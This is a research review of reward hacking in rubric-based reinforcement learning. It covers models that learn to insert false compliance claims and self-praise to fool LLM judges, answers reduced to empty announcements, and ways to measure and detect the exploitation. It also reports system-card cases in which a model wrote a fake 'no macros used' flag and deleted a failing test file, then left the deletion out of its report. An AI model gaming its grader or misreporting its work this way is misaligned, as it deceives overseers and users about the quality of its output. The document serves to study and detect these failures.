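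Variety alone doesn't seem to account for the difference in scores. On HealthBench, the researchers had the teacher write more varied answers, which raised the student's entropy. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the student's training reward was 0.709, compared with 0.711 with the usual answers and 0.776 after distillation. Keeping only the teacher's highest-scoring answers didn't help much either, since after 300 steps students that had learned from the best four of eight answers scored about the same as students that had learned from the worst four. The researchers didn't count compliance claims in either experiment. A direct test would be to delete the self-descriptions from the teacher's answers, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the claims return.

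### The same habit without a teacher

Other training runs suggest that a model can start praising itself without copying a teacher. In the clearest case, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, to follow complicated instructions. Their paper, *AdvancedIF*, describes no earlier stage in which the model learned from rubric-guided answers. Yet early in the experiments, the model began to add sentences such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" The researchers concluded that these sentences misled the judge into giving undeserved rewards.

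He and colleagues gave an answer a reward of 1 if the judge marked every criterion as met, and 0 otherwise. If only one criterion remained unmet, a claim that changed the judge's verdict on it would raise the reward from 0 to 1. The judge was also weak at first. Llama 4 Maverick agreed with human graders at an F1 of only 0.515 before they trained it on human verdicts, and 0.728 afterward.

One request, for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed party, allowed only five exclamation points. The model that had trained against the weak judge used 14, then added a note giving the total as five. It then rewrote the invitation repeatedly, adding more notes about meeting the limit, until the text broke off. The model that had trained against the better judge wrote a clean invitation without such notes, but used ten exclamation points. Its training had evidently discouraged the false claim without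 teaching it to count. Counting punctuation is better left to a program, like the mechanical criteria that Liu and Wang checked with a Python interpreter.

Claims of compliance can also accompany real content. In another request, a kindergarten teacher asked for up to five jokes about numbers, about half of them featuring fruit or vegetables. In a run without criteria against self-evaluation, the model supplied the jokes but followed each with a note, such as one saying that the joke mentions the number 5 and includes a vegetable. These notes were mostly true, but the model then wrongly claimed that about half the jokes featured fruit or vegetables, when four of the five did. In a run with the extra criteria, the model left out the notes but still got the proportion wrong, as all five jokes featured fruit or vegetables.

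Yun He and colleagues give examples of the behavior but no rates, so their results don't show how common it was. The study is not fully independent of the one on distillation, since Yun He and Richard Yuanzhe Pang of Meta worked on both. Still, the study makes it less likely that claims of compliance arise only in very small models or only after a model imitates a teacher.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) also found self-praise, in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, when they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on tasks that included creative writing and emotional support. In early runs the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, and its reward rose sharply without a matching improvement in quality. Among answers with suspiciously high rewards, the researchers found two patterns common enough to need a filter. Some answers opened by praising the user's question, and others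 praised themselves.

The filter's examples of self-praise include "The following content is a well-structured and comprehensive response" and a statement that the response follows the latest guidelines. Both resemble the sentences that Xinpeng Wang and colleagues found, although the tasks, judges and training methods were different. Praise for the user's question is different because it doesn't claim that the answer meets a criterion. Huang and colleagues also don't report rates or mention any earlier training on answers from a teacher that had seen the rubrics.

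*Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that models trained on creative writing learned to append justifications or praise to their stories because reward models gave higher scores to stories that included them. A reward model is a network trained to score answers, and here it was used without a rubric. The simplest kind outputs a single number. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained against this kind added explanations with a mean length of 417. The mean was 125 for a model that had only learned from example texts and 58 for one trained against a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before giving its verdict. The example texts evidently contained some of this commentary already. But the model with the longest explanations appears to have gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so its reward is a more likely cause than imitation.

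### When the announcement is all that remains

In most of these cases, the output still included an answer along with the praise. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the answers almost disappeared. The model trained on problems with known solutions, and a second language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, acted as judge by comparing each answer with the correct one. Training collapsed, and the model produced little more than openings such as "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge kept rewarding these openings, although no reasoning followed.

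These openings promise work instead of claiming it is complete, but they exploit the same weakness, which is that the judge gives credit for an announcement. The judge did so even though it had the correct solution to compare with, which most rubric judges lack. The run did not use rubrics, so it is weak evidence of how often rubric training fails this way, but it shows that training can amplify a judge's mistake until the announcement completely replaces the answer.

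Answers can also become hollow without claiming compliance. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models on questions from RubricHub Science, which Xinpeng Wang and colleagues also used, and on medical questions from the same collection. They describe no preliminary training on teacher-written answers. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and lists of placeholders, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. All the late answers to scientific questions reached the length limit.

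A stronger judge that played no part in training scored the 8-billion-parameter model on a separate set of research questions. The model's scores peaked at 67.5% and then fell to about 46% by step 600. The headings and placeholders resemble the outlines about solid-state drives, which suggests that reinforcement learning can produce hollow answers without a teacher. But Yang and colleagues did not count compliance claims, so we can't tell from their runs whether claims would have appeared in the missing comparison.

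Rubric training can go wrong without the model claiming compliance. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) saw loosely worded criteria as the main problem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a 72-billion-parameter judge and compared its answers with GPT-4.1's. With fixed rubrics, the model's win rate peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

In one example, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only that the output be a script, and the model wrote a Python program. In another, the model answered an Arabic question in a mixture of Arabic, Chinese characters and symbols, because no criterion specified the language. The judge had not mistaken a claim of compliance for actual compliance in either case. The Python program was a script, so a judge that ignored such claims would still have rewarded it.

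## Which judge errors training exploits

The examples of self-praising models show that training can lead models to claim compliance, but they don't show how much rubric gaming consists of such claims. To estimate that, researchers can collect the undeserved points in a training run and sort them by cause. They can also plant a known weakness in a judge and measure how long it takes for the model to start exploiting it during training.

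### A panel to check the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues collected cases of undeserved points from four training runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. Two runs used 12,519 medical questions and two used 19,806 scientific ones. In each subject, one run had a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other had a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with otherwise identical settings. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers against the same rubrics. The panel's grades were not used in training, so the model could not adapt to them.

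Before training, the researchers compared candidate judges' verdicts on the untrained model's answers with the panel's majority verdict. The table gives mistakes as a share of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medical: wrongly credited | Medical: wrongly refused | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
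| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All three judges wrongly gave credit more often than they wrongly refused it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes this as the usual pattern for rubric judges. Mahmoud and colleagues did not use the most lenient judge in the table for training. It belongs to the same model family as Qwen3-32B, the judge that accepted compliance claims in Xinpeng Wang and colleagues' runs.

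The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of about 3,200 verdicts per subject, its unanimous verdicts agreed with those of human experts at an F1 of about 80, averaged over passes and fails. GPT-OSS-120B did equally well, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The graded answers came from older models that had not trained against any of these judges, and the panel could be less reliable on answers from models that had. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which training against reasoning judges produced answers that also fooled the stronger judge meant to check them.

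### How much of the new credit was wrong

A model that has trained for a while may earn more points because its answers have improved or because it has found mistakes in the judge. To separate these, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model, taken every 25 training steps. Their exploitation rate is the share of newly credited points that the whole panel rejects:

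E = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

Here w is the weight of a criterion. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. The sums run over all criteria for 300 test questions.

The invented rubric on soap gives 10 points for the two ends of the molecule, 5 for the droplets and 5 for hard water. If the judge credited only hard water at the previous checkpoint and now credits everything, the new credit is worth 15 points. If the whole panel accepts the droplets but rejects the explanation of the molecule, the rate is 10/15, or 67%. If even one panel member accepts that explanation, the rate falls to zero. Requiring every panel member to reject the credit makes the measure conservative, as long as the panel isn't too harsh.

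| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of each batch of new credit was wrong. The judge's scores kept rising, while the panel's average score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

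The exploitation rate can rise even if a model is not getting better at fooling its judge. Real improvements become scarcer as training goes on, so a larger share of the new credit may come from borderline criteria that the judge credits at one checkpoint but not the next. Each time the verdict returns to "met", it counts as new credit. But random changes of verdict would not explain why the weak judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's scores had stalled, and the exploitation rate did not rise under the strong judge.

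Training also seems to have widened the difference between the judges. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about two to four times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B on the untrained model's answers, and about seven times as many during training. The two counts use different rules, since the first treats a credit as wrong if a majority of the panel rejected it, while the second includes only new credits that the panel rejected unanimously. Even so, the comparison suggests that a test on fixed answers can understate how many wrong credits a weak judge will give during training.

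As a check, Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, with a different grader, GPT-4.1. The model trained against the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain, although Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at a quarter. The model trained against the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, wrote better answers according to the panel, but the exploitation rate still began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

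### What the judges got wrong

The exploitation rate counts wrong credit but doesn't show what caused it. To find the causes, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a one-sentence diagnosis of each of the 53,447 errors in the four runs, then sorted the diagnoses into three main types. The last column of the table shows how a compliance claim could have led to each type of error, and is not part of their scheme.

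| Type | Share | What the judge did | Possible role of a compliance claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | 36.0% | Credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them | The answer supplies one part and claims to have supplied the rest |
| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | Credited a point the answer never stated, or a bare statement without the required reasons | The answer says that it has given the reasons |
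| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | Accepted a related idea, or anything on the right topic | The answer repeats the key terms of the criterion |

The most common specific error, at 32.9%, was to credit an answer that met one required condition but missed another. The judge made this error even though it had been instructed to refuse credit if any part of a criterion was missing. In another 16.6% of the errors, the judge credited a main point without its required reason, contrast or qualification. In one diagnosis, the judge had found a recommendation but not the required explanation of why it was necessary.

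These figures don't show whether compliance claims were common or almost absent. GPT-5.4 was given the criterion and the judge's and the panel's explanations of their verdicts, but not the answer, and it was told not to mention the answer's content. If a student wrote "The structure of soap is fully explained" and the judge accepted this, GPT-5.4 might report that the judge had inferred an explanation that was missing from the answer. That diagnosis would also fit an answer that made no such claim and merely sounded knowledgeable. The sorting scheme had an "other" option, but no category for claims about the answer itself.

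The mix of errors hardly changed during training. In one of Xinpeng Wang and colleagues' runs, compliance claims spread to about three quarters of the answers. A similar spread here would probably have raised the share of errors in which the judge credited unstated content. The stable mix therefore suggests that most of the wrong credit came from ordinary leniency, but this evidence is weak because claims could have contributed to all three types of error.

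There are also two reasons to expect fewer claims in these runs. Mahmoud and colleagues describe no preliminary training on answers from a teacher that had seen the rubric, so the model had no such answers to imitate. Their judges had to explain every verdict, while Xinpeng Wang and colleagues' judge returned only a yes or a no. A judge that has to name the supporting content may be less likely to accept a claim that the content exists, but neither study tested this.

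### Credit that survives without the content

Fan and Yoon came closer to measuring how much credit an empty statement can get. Their category of vacuous credit includes credit for empty assurances, generic safety advice and defensive qualifications. They had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers that had received credit during training, each in two ways. One edit removed everything that met a particular criterion but kept the generic statements, and the other did the reverse. The table shows how often a judge that had credited the original answer also credited the edited one.

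| Judge | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The judges still gave most of the credit to answers without the content that should have earned it, so they would give a model little incentive to add that content. But the experiment doesn't show that the generic statements earned the credit, because the judges might have credited almost any answer on the right topic. A third edit that removed both the content and the generic statements would have distinguished these explanations.

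Removing only the generic statements led the judges to withdraw 5% to 7% of their credit, even though the required content remained. This is only a rough measure of the statements' own effect, because some of the reversals may be inconsistency that would also appear if the judges graded an unedited answer twice. Fan and Yoon don't report that comparison. When the content was present, the generic statements had a small effect compared with the judges' general leniency.

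When Fan and Yoon trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench questions against each of these judges, the reward rose while scores from a stronger panel fell. Throughout training, the judges still gave credit for content that was missing from the answers. Fan and Yoon used one random seed for each setting, so the exact curves could differ in another run.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a broader set of failures. A language model wrote both the tasks and the rubrics for the training runs, which covered medical, legal, financial and scientific work. The researchers found 12,147 pairs of answers in which the one the rubric favored lost when a judge compared the two without seeing the rubric. They used GPT-5.5 to sort these pairs into categories.

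About a third of the winning answers contained wrong or unsafe material that no criterion penalized. One business report treated an entire market as the firm's own revenue and recommended immediate entry, yet scored 0.68 against 0.32 for the better answer. Ambiguous criteria accounted for 29% of the cases and faulty answer keys for 14%. In the medical runs, ambiguous criteria accounted for 35% and invented citations for another 10%.

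None of the main categories is for compliance claims. Some claims may fall under ambiguous criteria, which included wording such as "mentions in some way" that a passing mention could satisfy. Dai and colleagues describe models that name the expected topics without giving the facts behind them, which is close to the copied keywords in Xinpeng Wang and colleagues' definition. Shan and Shao treat such keyword copying as one of three main types of language-based reward hacking, but they are synthesizing other work and give no count. The available counts therefore don't show what share of rubric gaming consists of compliance claims, though they do show that training can exploit many other weaknesses.

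### A warning from the model's own probabilities

A panel of three expensive models is a costly way to monitor training. Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. They show the current model a question together with its rubric and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how likely the same model would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

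gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and rubric)]

The calculation averages the log-probabilities over the tokens in each answer, so length doesn't determine the result. If a typical token has a probability of 50% with the rubric and 40% without it, the gap is log(0.40/0.50), or about −0.22. The gap moves toward zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

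In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of .91 to .97. Under the weak judges, the gap stopped closing partway through training, at about the point where the panel's scores stopped improving. The weak judges' own scores did not show this, since they were highest at or near the end. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score on a 100-point scale, while stopping at the highest training reward would have lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points.

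The measure depends on the model writing good answers when it sees the rubric. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel gave those answers an average of 0.81. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. The model could therefore supply much of the missing content but lacked information about which content the rubric required.

A model that switched from explanations to compliance claims would probably widen the gap, because its substantive answers would become less likely without the rubric. The instructions for the ten answers also forbid any mention of the rubric. But the measure could miss the change if training made the model praise its own answers whether or not it saw the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test the measure on a model that made compliance claims.

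### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues used 500 questions to compare the medical model trained against the strong judge with the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it graded with the rubrics, but preferred the earlier version on 78.4% when it assessed overall quality without them.

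| Quality, from 1 to 7 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. Across 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style of writing. Only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, the model's success on the first group rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

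These answers contained more of what the rubrics rewarded, so a judge could correctly give them credit. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, where success rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A judge that rejected every claim of compliance would still reward the stock advice to see a doctor.

The comparison without rubrics is also biased, because the panel's instructions were to count false statements and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. The scale for factual correctness also depends on the number of errors, so a longer answer can score lower even if the same proportion of its statements is true. The proportion of false statements in an answer had almost no relation to how many presence criteria it met. The trained model's lower factual score may therefore partly reflect the length of its answers, although a patient who reads more false statements may still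 be worse off.

HealthBench's rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding unwanted content. On those questions, the panel's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because HealthBench differs in other ways and nobody retrained the model with a more balanced rubric. Dai and colleagues' count also fits the explanation. The most common failure they found was a missing penalty for wrong content, while a missing reward for good content accounted for at most 1% of the cases.

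### A planted reward for self-praise

In ordinary training, researchers can't easily tell which of a judge's many weaknesses the model has found. Xuekang Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a weakness of their own. Their system, CHERRL, uses two judges. One grades the answer against the rubric as usual. The other ignores quality and looks for a single feature, such as self-praise. The model trains on the combined score:

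training reward = clean score + α·b

Here b is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the size of the bonus. In the main experiments α was 0.5, half the range of the clean score. A self-praising answer with a clean score of 0.3 would therefore beat a modest answer with a clean score of 0.7.

Xuekang Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with Qwen3.5-27B in both judging roles. They used two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions. On each, they tried four bonuses, one each for favored words, a particular format, warm phrases and self-praise. In practice, self-praise included statements that the answer complied and closing remarks about how well it met the user's needs, so it is largely the same as compliance claims.

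The researchers tracked two quantities to find when a model began to exploit a bonus. One was the reward gap, the average difference between the training reward and the clean score. Only the bonus separates the two, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of the answers earned it. The other was the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature, according to a simple pattern search. The onset is the first step at which both quantities, smoothed over five steps, pass their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, the researchers tried 12 combinations, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%. They took the most common result as the onset and reported the full range.

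| Dataset | Bonus for | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Favored words, such as "empower" | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Favored words, such as "feel free" | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Warm phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |

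In the other two runs, which rewarded warm phrases on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench, the model never exploited the bonus. Self-praise was the last feature to start spreading on both datasets. Every feature except the format gained at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after it started spreading.

### Why self-praise took off late

Xuekang Wang and colleagues explain the delay with the odds ratio in the last column, which they calculated from the first 60 steps. It divides the odds of finding the feature in successful answers, those with a clean score above 0.5, by the odds of finding it in unsuccessful ones. If 5% of successful answers and 9% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the odds ratio would be (5/95) / (9/91), or 0.53. A value below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers, so training for quality would discourage it at first. A feature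 with a value above 1 would spread along with good answers.

This explanation fits the broad pattern in the table, but six runs are a small sample, and further tests weaken it. The researchers repeated two of the runs with the bonus α set to 0.3 and to 1.0. At both settings, the format bonus on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the favored words on HealthBench, yet the model took much longer to exploit it. At α = 0.3, for example, the format bonus had an odds ratio of 0.88 and an onset at step 316, compared with 0.79 and step 133 for the favored words.

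How often the model produces a feature by chance may matter more. With a bonus of 0.5, a self-praising answer should usually beat the others in its group, even if its content is somewhat worse, but the model has to write one first. Xuekang Wang and colleagues suspect that the model never exploited two of the bonuses because it rarely produced the features they reward. Difficulty is unlikely to have delayed self-praise, because the untrained model produced it in 95% of trials when asked, compared with only 66% for the required format.

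If rarity is the obstacle, a model that has already learned to describe its own answers should start exploiting a lenient judge sooner. That would fit Xinpeng Wang and colleagues' finding that claims spread after a student had copied a teacher's answers. It fits less well with Yun He and colleagues' finding that their model began praising itself early without any such stage, though that model was much larger and its reward was all or nothing.

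### What a planted bonus can establish

CHERRL's second judge rewards self-praise because it is instructed to. The experiment therefore shows what happens if a judge rewards self-praise, but it does not show that ordinary judges do. It also simulates a particular kind of mistake, in which self-praise earns a bonus on top of the clean score, so good content with self-praise still beats self-praise alone. In Xinpeng Wang and colleagues' runs, by contrast, the judge accepted the claim as a substitute for the content.

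The clean score provides some evidence that an ordinary judge does not reward self-praise by default. As self-praise spread, the training reward rose but the clean score stagnated or fell. If Qwen3.5-27B rewarded self-praise by default, its clean score should have risen too, unless the content got worse and canceled the gain. Two of the researchers also graded answers from 24 training steps, and the clean score differed from their grades by an average of 0.095 on a scale of 0 to 1.

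Once the model found the self-praise bonus, that bonus did more damage than any other. The table shows IFBench scores for the models trained on VerInstruct and HealthBench scores for the models trained on HealthBench. IFBench is a separate test of following instructions.

| | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No planted bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for favored words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
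| Bonus for a format | 27.3 | Not exploited |
| Bonus for warm phrases | Not exploited | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Both self-praising models ended up worse than the untrained model. Part of the loss on IFBench could come from closing remarks that break a length limit or a rule about how an answer must end. That explanation is less likely for HealthBench, which grades medical content. Results on general tests were mixed. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Xuekang Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may share some of the planted preferences. The evidence for this is thin, because self-praise training on HealthBench lowered the Arena-Hard score from 10.6 to 8.5.

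### Finding the onset in training logs

Developers who train with an ordinary judge have no clean score to compare with the reward. Xuekang Wang and colleagues therefore built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, which works without one. It is a language model with tools for reading training logs and running calculations on them. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores at each step, but not to the bonus or the name of the planted feature.

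In its successful searches, the agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed, and measures how common the suspected feature is at several points in between. It then examines the steps where the feature starts to spread. Running on Qwen3.5-plus, it dated the onset of self-praise to step 482 on VerInstruct and step 454 on HealthBench, close to the reference values of 478 and 460. Its errors over all six runs totaled 120 steps, and the searches cost about five cents per run. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, had total errors of 269 to 420 steps with three Claude models.

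A simpler monitor read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It missed three of the six cases, including self-praise on HealthBench, and placed the start of self-praise on VerInstruct 146 steps too early. Showing it the scores didn't help it find the cases it had missed. A polite closing or a remark about quality can look harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it appears in many more answers than before.

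Each of the six logs contained one planted feature that the model had learned to exploit. The researchers didn't report results for the two runs in which the model ignored the bonus, or for training without a bonus. Their test therefore shows how accurately the agent can date a known kind of problem, but not how often it would raise a false alarm.

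## What developers have observed in production models

Most of the training runs described so far used small models that researchers trained to study. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published evidence from the training of commercial models. Much of it concerns grader awareness, where a model represents, in its text or only internally, that its output will be graded. A model can be aware of a grader without gaming it, so grader awareness matters for compliance claims only if it changes what the model writes.

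### Translating activations into words

As a language model reads and writes, it converts every token into long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to translate activations into words. It consists of two models, both adapted from the model under study. One turns the activations for a token into a short description. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training reduces the average error:

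L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original list of numbers and ĥ is the reconstruction. A description that helps the second model rebuild h presumably contains some of the information in h. The autoencoders in the paper recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and many contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than specifics, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens.

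Researchers can check a description of a passage against the passage itself, but they can't check a description of what a model represents about its grader this way, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such descriptions by intervening on the model. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the background instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, converted the edited text back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd answers more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. In this toy case, the descriptions had captured something that influenced the answer.

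### A false label and a deleted test

Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety and performance, describes two training transcripts in which a tool found hidden signs of grader awareness. In one, the instructions forbade macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it defined a variable, "No_macro_used=True", that the rest of the script never used.

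This is a false compliance claim written in code. It did nothing for the program and could matter only to a person or system checking the script. The tool's descriptions of those tokens included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". The model's visible text contained no mention of grading.

In the second transcript, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted the file containing that test, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then accurately reported that all five target tests passed but left out the deletion, which hid the damage. Descriptions of about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader. The background instructions had mentioned a reward for passing tests, so the model had good reason to represent one.

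Anthropic also examined the second transcript with an older method, which breaks activations into recurring features. The researchers found a feature associated with knowingly breaking rules but none for graders, and they suspected that the method was too limited to detect grader awareness. They called the phenomenon rare and did not test whether it caused either behavior.

### How common grader awareness was

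Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported a systematic count. The two products share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards. The researchers studied coding tasks from training and grouped them by the risk of "grader hacking", in which the model could earn more reward by exploiting a grader that was itself a model. LLM judges create the same risk in rubric training.

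The researchers picked 50 random tokens that the model had written in each transcript, and the tool described the activations for each. A language model searched the descriptions for references to a grader. Claude then read any descriptions that contained one, along with nearby text and summaries of the task and transcript, and decided whether the transcript showed unspoken grader awareness. It classified the awareness as nominal if the model only registered that a grader existed, or exploitative if the model considered how the grader would interpret the model's actions.

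Anthropic presents the rates in charts. The table gives the values that Digital Applied read from those charts for *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), its guide for software teams.

| Transcripts | Any unspoken grader awareness | Exploitative awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks at high risk of grader hacking | About 24% | About 6% |
| Training tasks at low risk | About 3% | About 0.5% |
| Real coding work inside Anthropic | About 3% | Not given |

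Sampling 50 tokens catches sustained awareness but can miss a brief thought. If a fraction q of a transcript's tokens show awareness, the chance of sampling at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^50

For the transcript with the deleted test, where q was about 10%, P would be over 99%. If only 1% of the tokens showed awareness, P would be about 39%, so the true rates could be higher than those in the table.

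The low rates may also include false alarms. If the tool wrongly mentioned a grader at one token in 1,600, about 3% of transcripts would contain a false mention in the sample, although the second pass should remove some of these. In a related test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the tool found signs that a model suspected an evaluation in 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Such errors can't easily explain the eightfold difference between high-risk and low-risk tasks, unless the high-risk tasks contained more language about grading.

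Anthropic checked the pattern with a second measure. The researchers recorded activations for the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and for versions that also mentioned a training episode, a grader or an LLM judge. The difference between the two sets gave a direction in the activations that corresponds roughly to being graded. Activations from high-risk tasks lay further along this direction than those from low-risk tasks. Among the high-risk tasks, activations lay further along it in transcripts that the first method had marked as aware.

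Awareness also rose during training, mostly in the high-risk tasks. Nominal awareness rose more than exploitative awareness. A separate monitor checked only the model's written reasoning for references to guidelines or instructions that were not in the task. It also flagged more transcripts as training went on, but far fewer than the tool that read activations.

A rise in nominal awareness would be unsurprising, because a model trained on thousands of graded tasks could learn to recognize them even if doing so didn't increase its reward. The April and June cards don't show that awareness grew between the two models, because the April card described selected cases and gave no comparable rate.

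### Suppressing grader awareness

The central experiment tested whether grader awareness affected the model's writing. It used activation steering, which adds or subtracts a chosen direction in a model's activations while the model is running. To suppress grader awareness, the researchers worked out a direction v from pairs of phrases and subtracted a small multiple of it:

v = h("… writing code in a training environment and will be graded:") − h("… writing code:")

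h′ = h − s·v

Here h stands for the activations, h′ for the activations after steering, and s for the strength of the intervention. The researchers made two more directions from phrases about exploiting an LLM judge. Their control direction was the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it. They kept the strength low enough that writing quality barely declined.

They then counted three habits in the model's messages to users on a random sample of high-risk tasks:

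- flagging minor decisions as judgment calls
- "virtue signaling" about its own conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

Suppressing grader awareness made these habits less common and lowered the reward the model earned for its behavior on the same tasks. Steering with the direction most specific to exploiting a judge lowered the reward most. Anthropic found that steering mainly changed how the model presented its work, while the content of its solutions and its approach to the code stayed largely the same.

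The third habit is the closest to a compliance claim. Digital Applied gives "as you asked" as an example. The experiment provides evidence that representing a grader causes a frontier model to make such declarations more often, which the academic training runs did not test. The experiment doesn't show that the declarations were false.

The fall in reward also does not prove that the grader was rewarding these sentences. Steering could have changed something else that affected the score, and Anthropic did not measure steering's other effects. A more direct test would have the same grader score finished answers with and without the declarations.

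### From training to real use

Anthropic had two reasons to worry about grader awareness. The model might behave well only when its activations represented a grader, in which case good habits from training would not carry over to real use. Or training might teach it a general tendency to exploit whatever standard it was judged by.

Some evidence supported the first. The representations were much less active in real coding sessions than in high-risk training tasks, and suppressing them reduced behavior that training had rewarded. But that behavior was mostly presentation, and Anthropic doubted that all of it was desirable. It would do little harm if the model announced its good conduct less often in real use.

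In a further experiment, the researchers rewrote the user's messages in some training tasks to sound more realistic and added parts of the software that real users work with. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, but measured grader awareness fell only modestly. Other features of the training tasks must therefore encourage the habits, in addition to grader awareness. For example, a stiffly worded request may prompt a formal report on how the model met each instruction, whether or not the model represents a grader.

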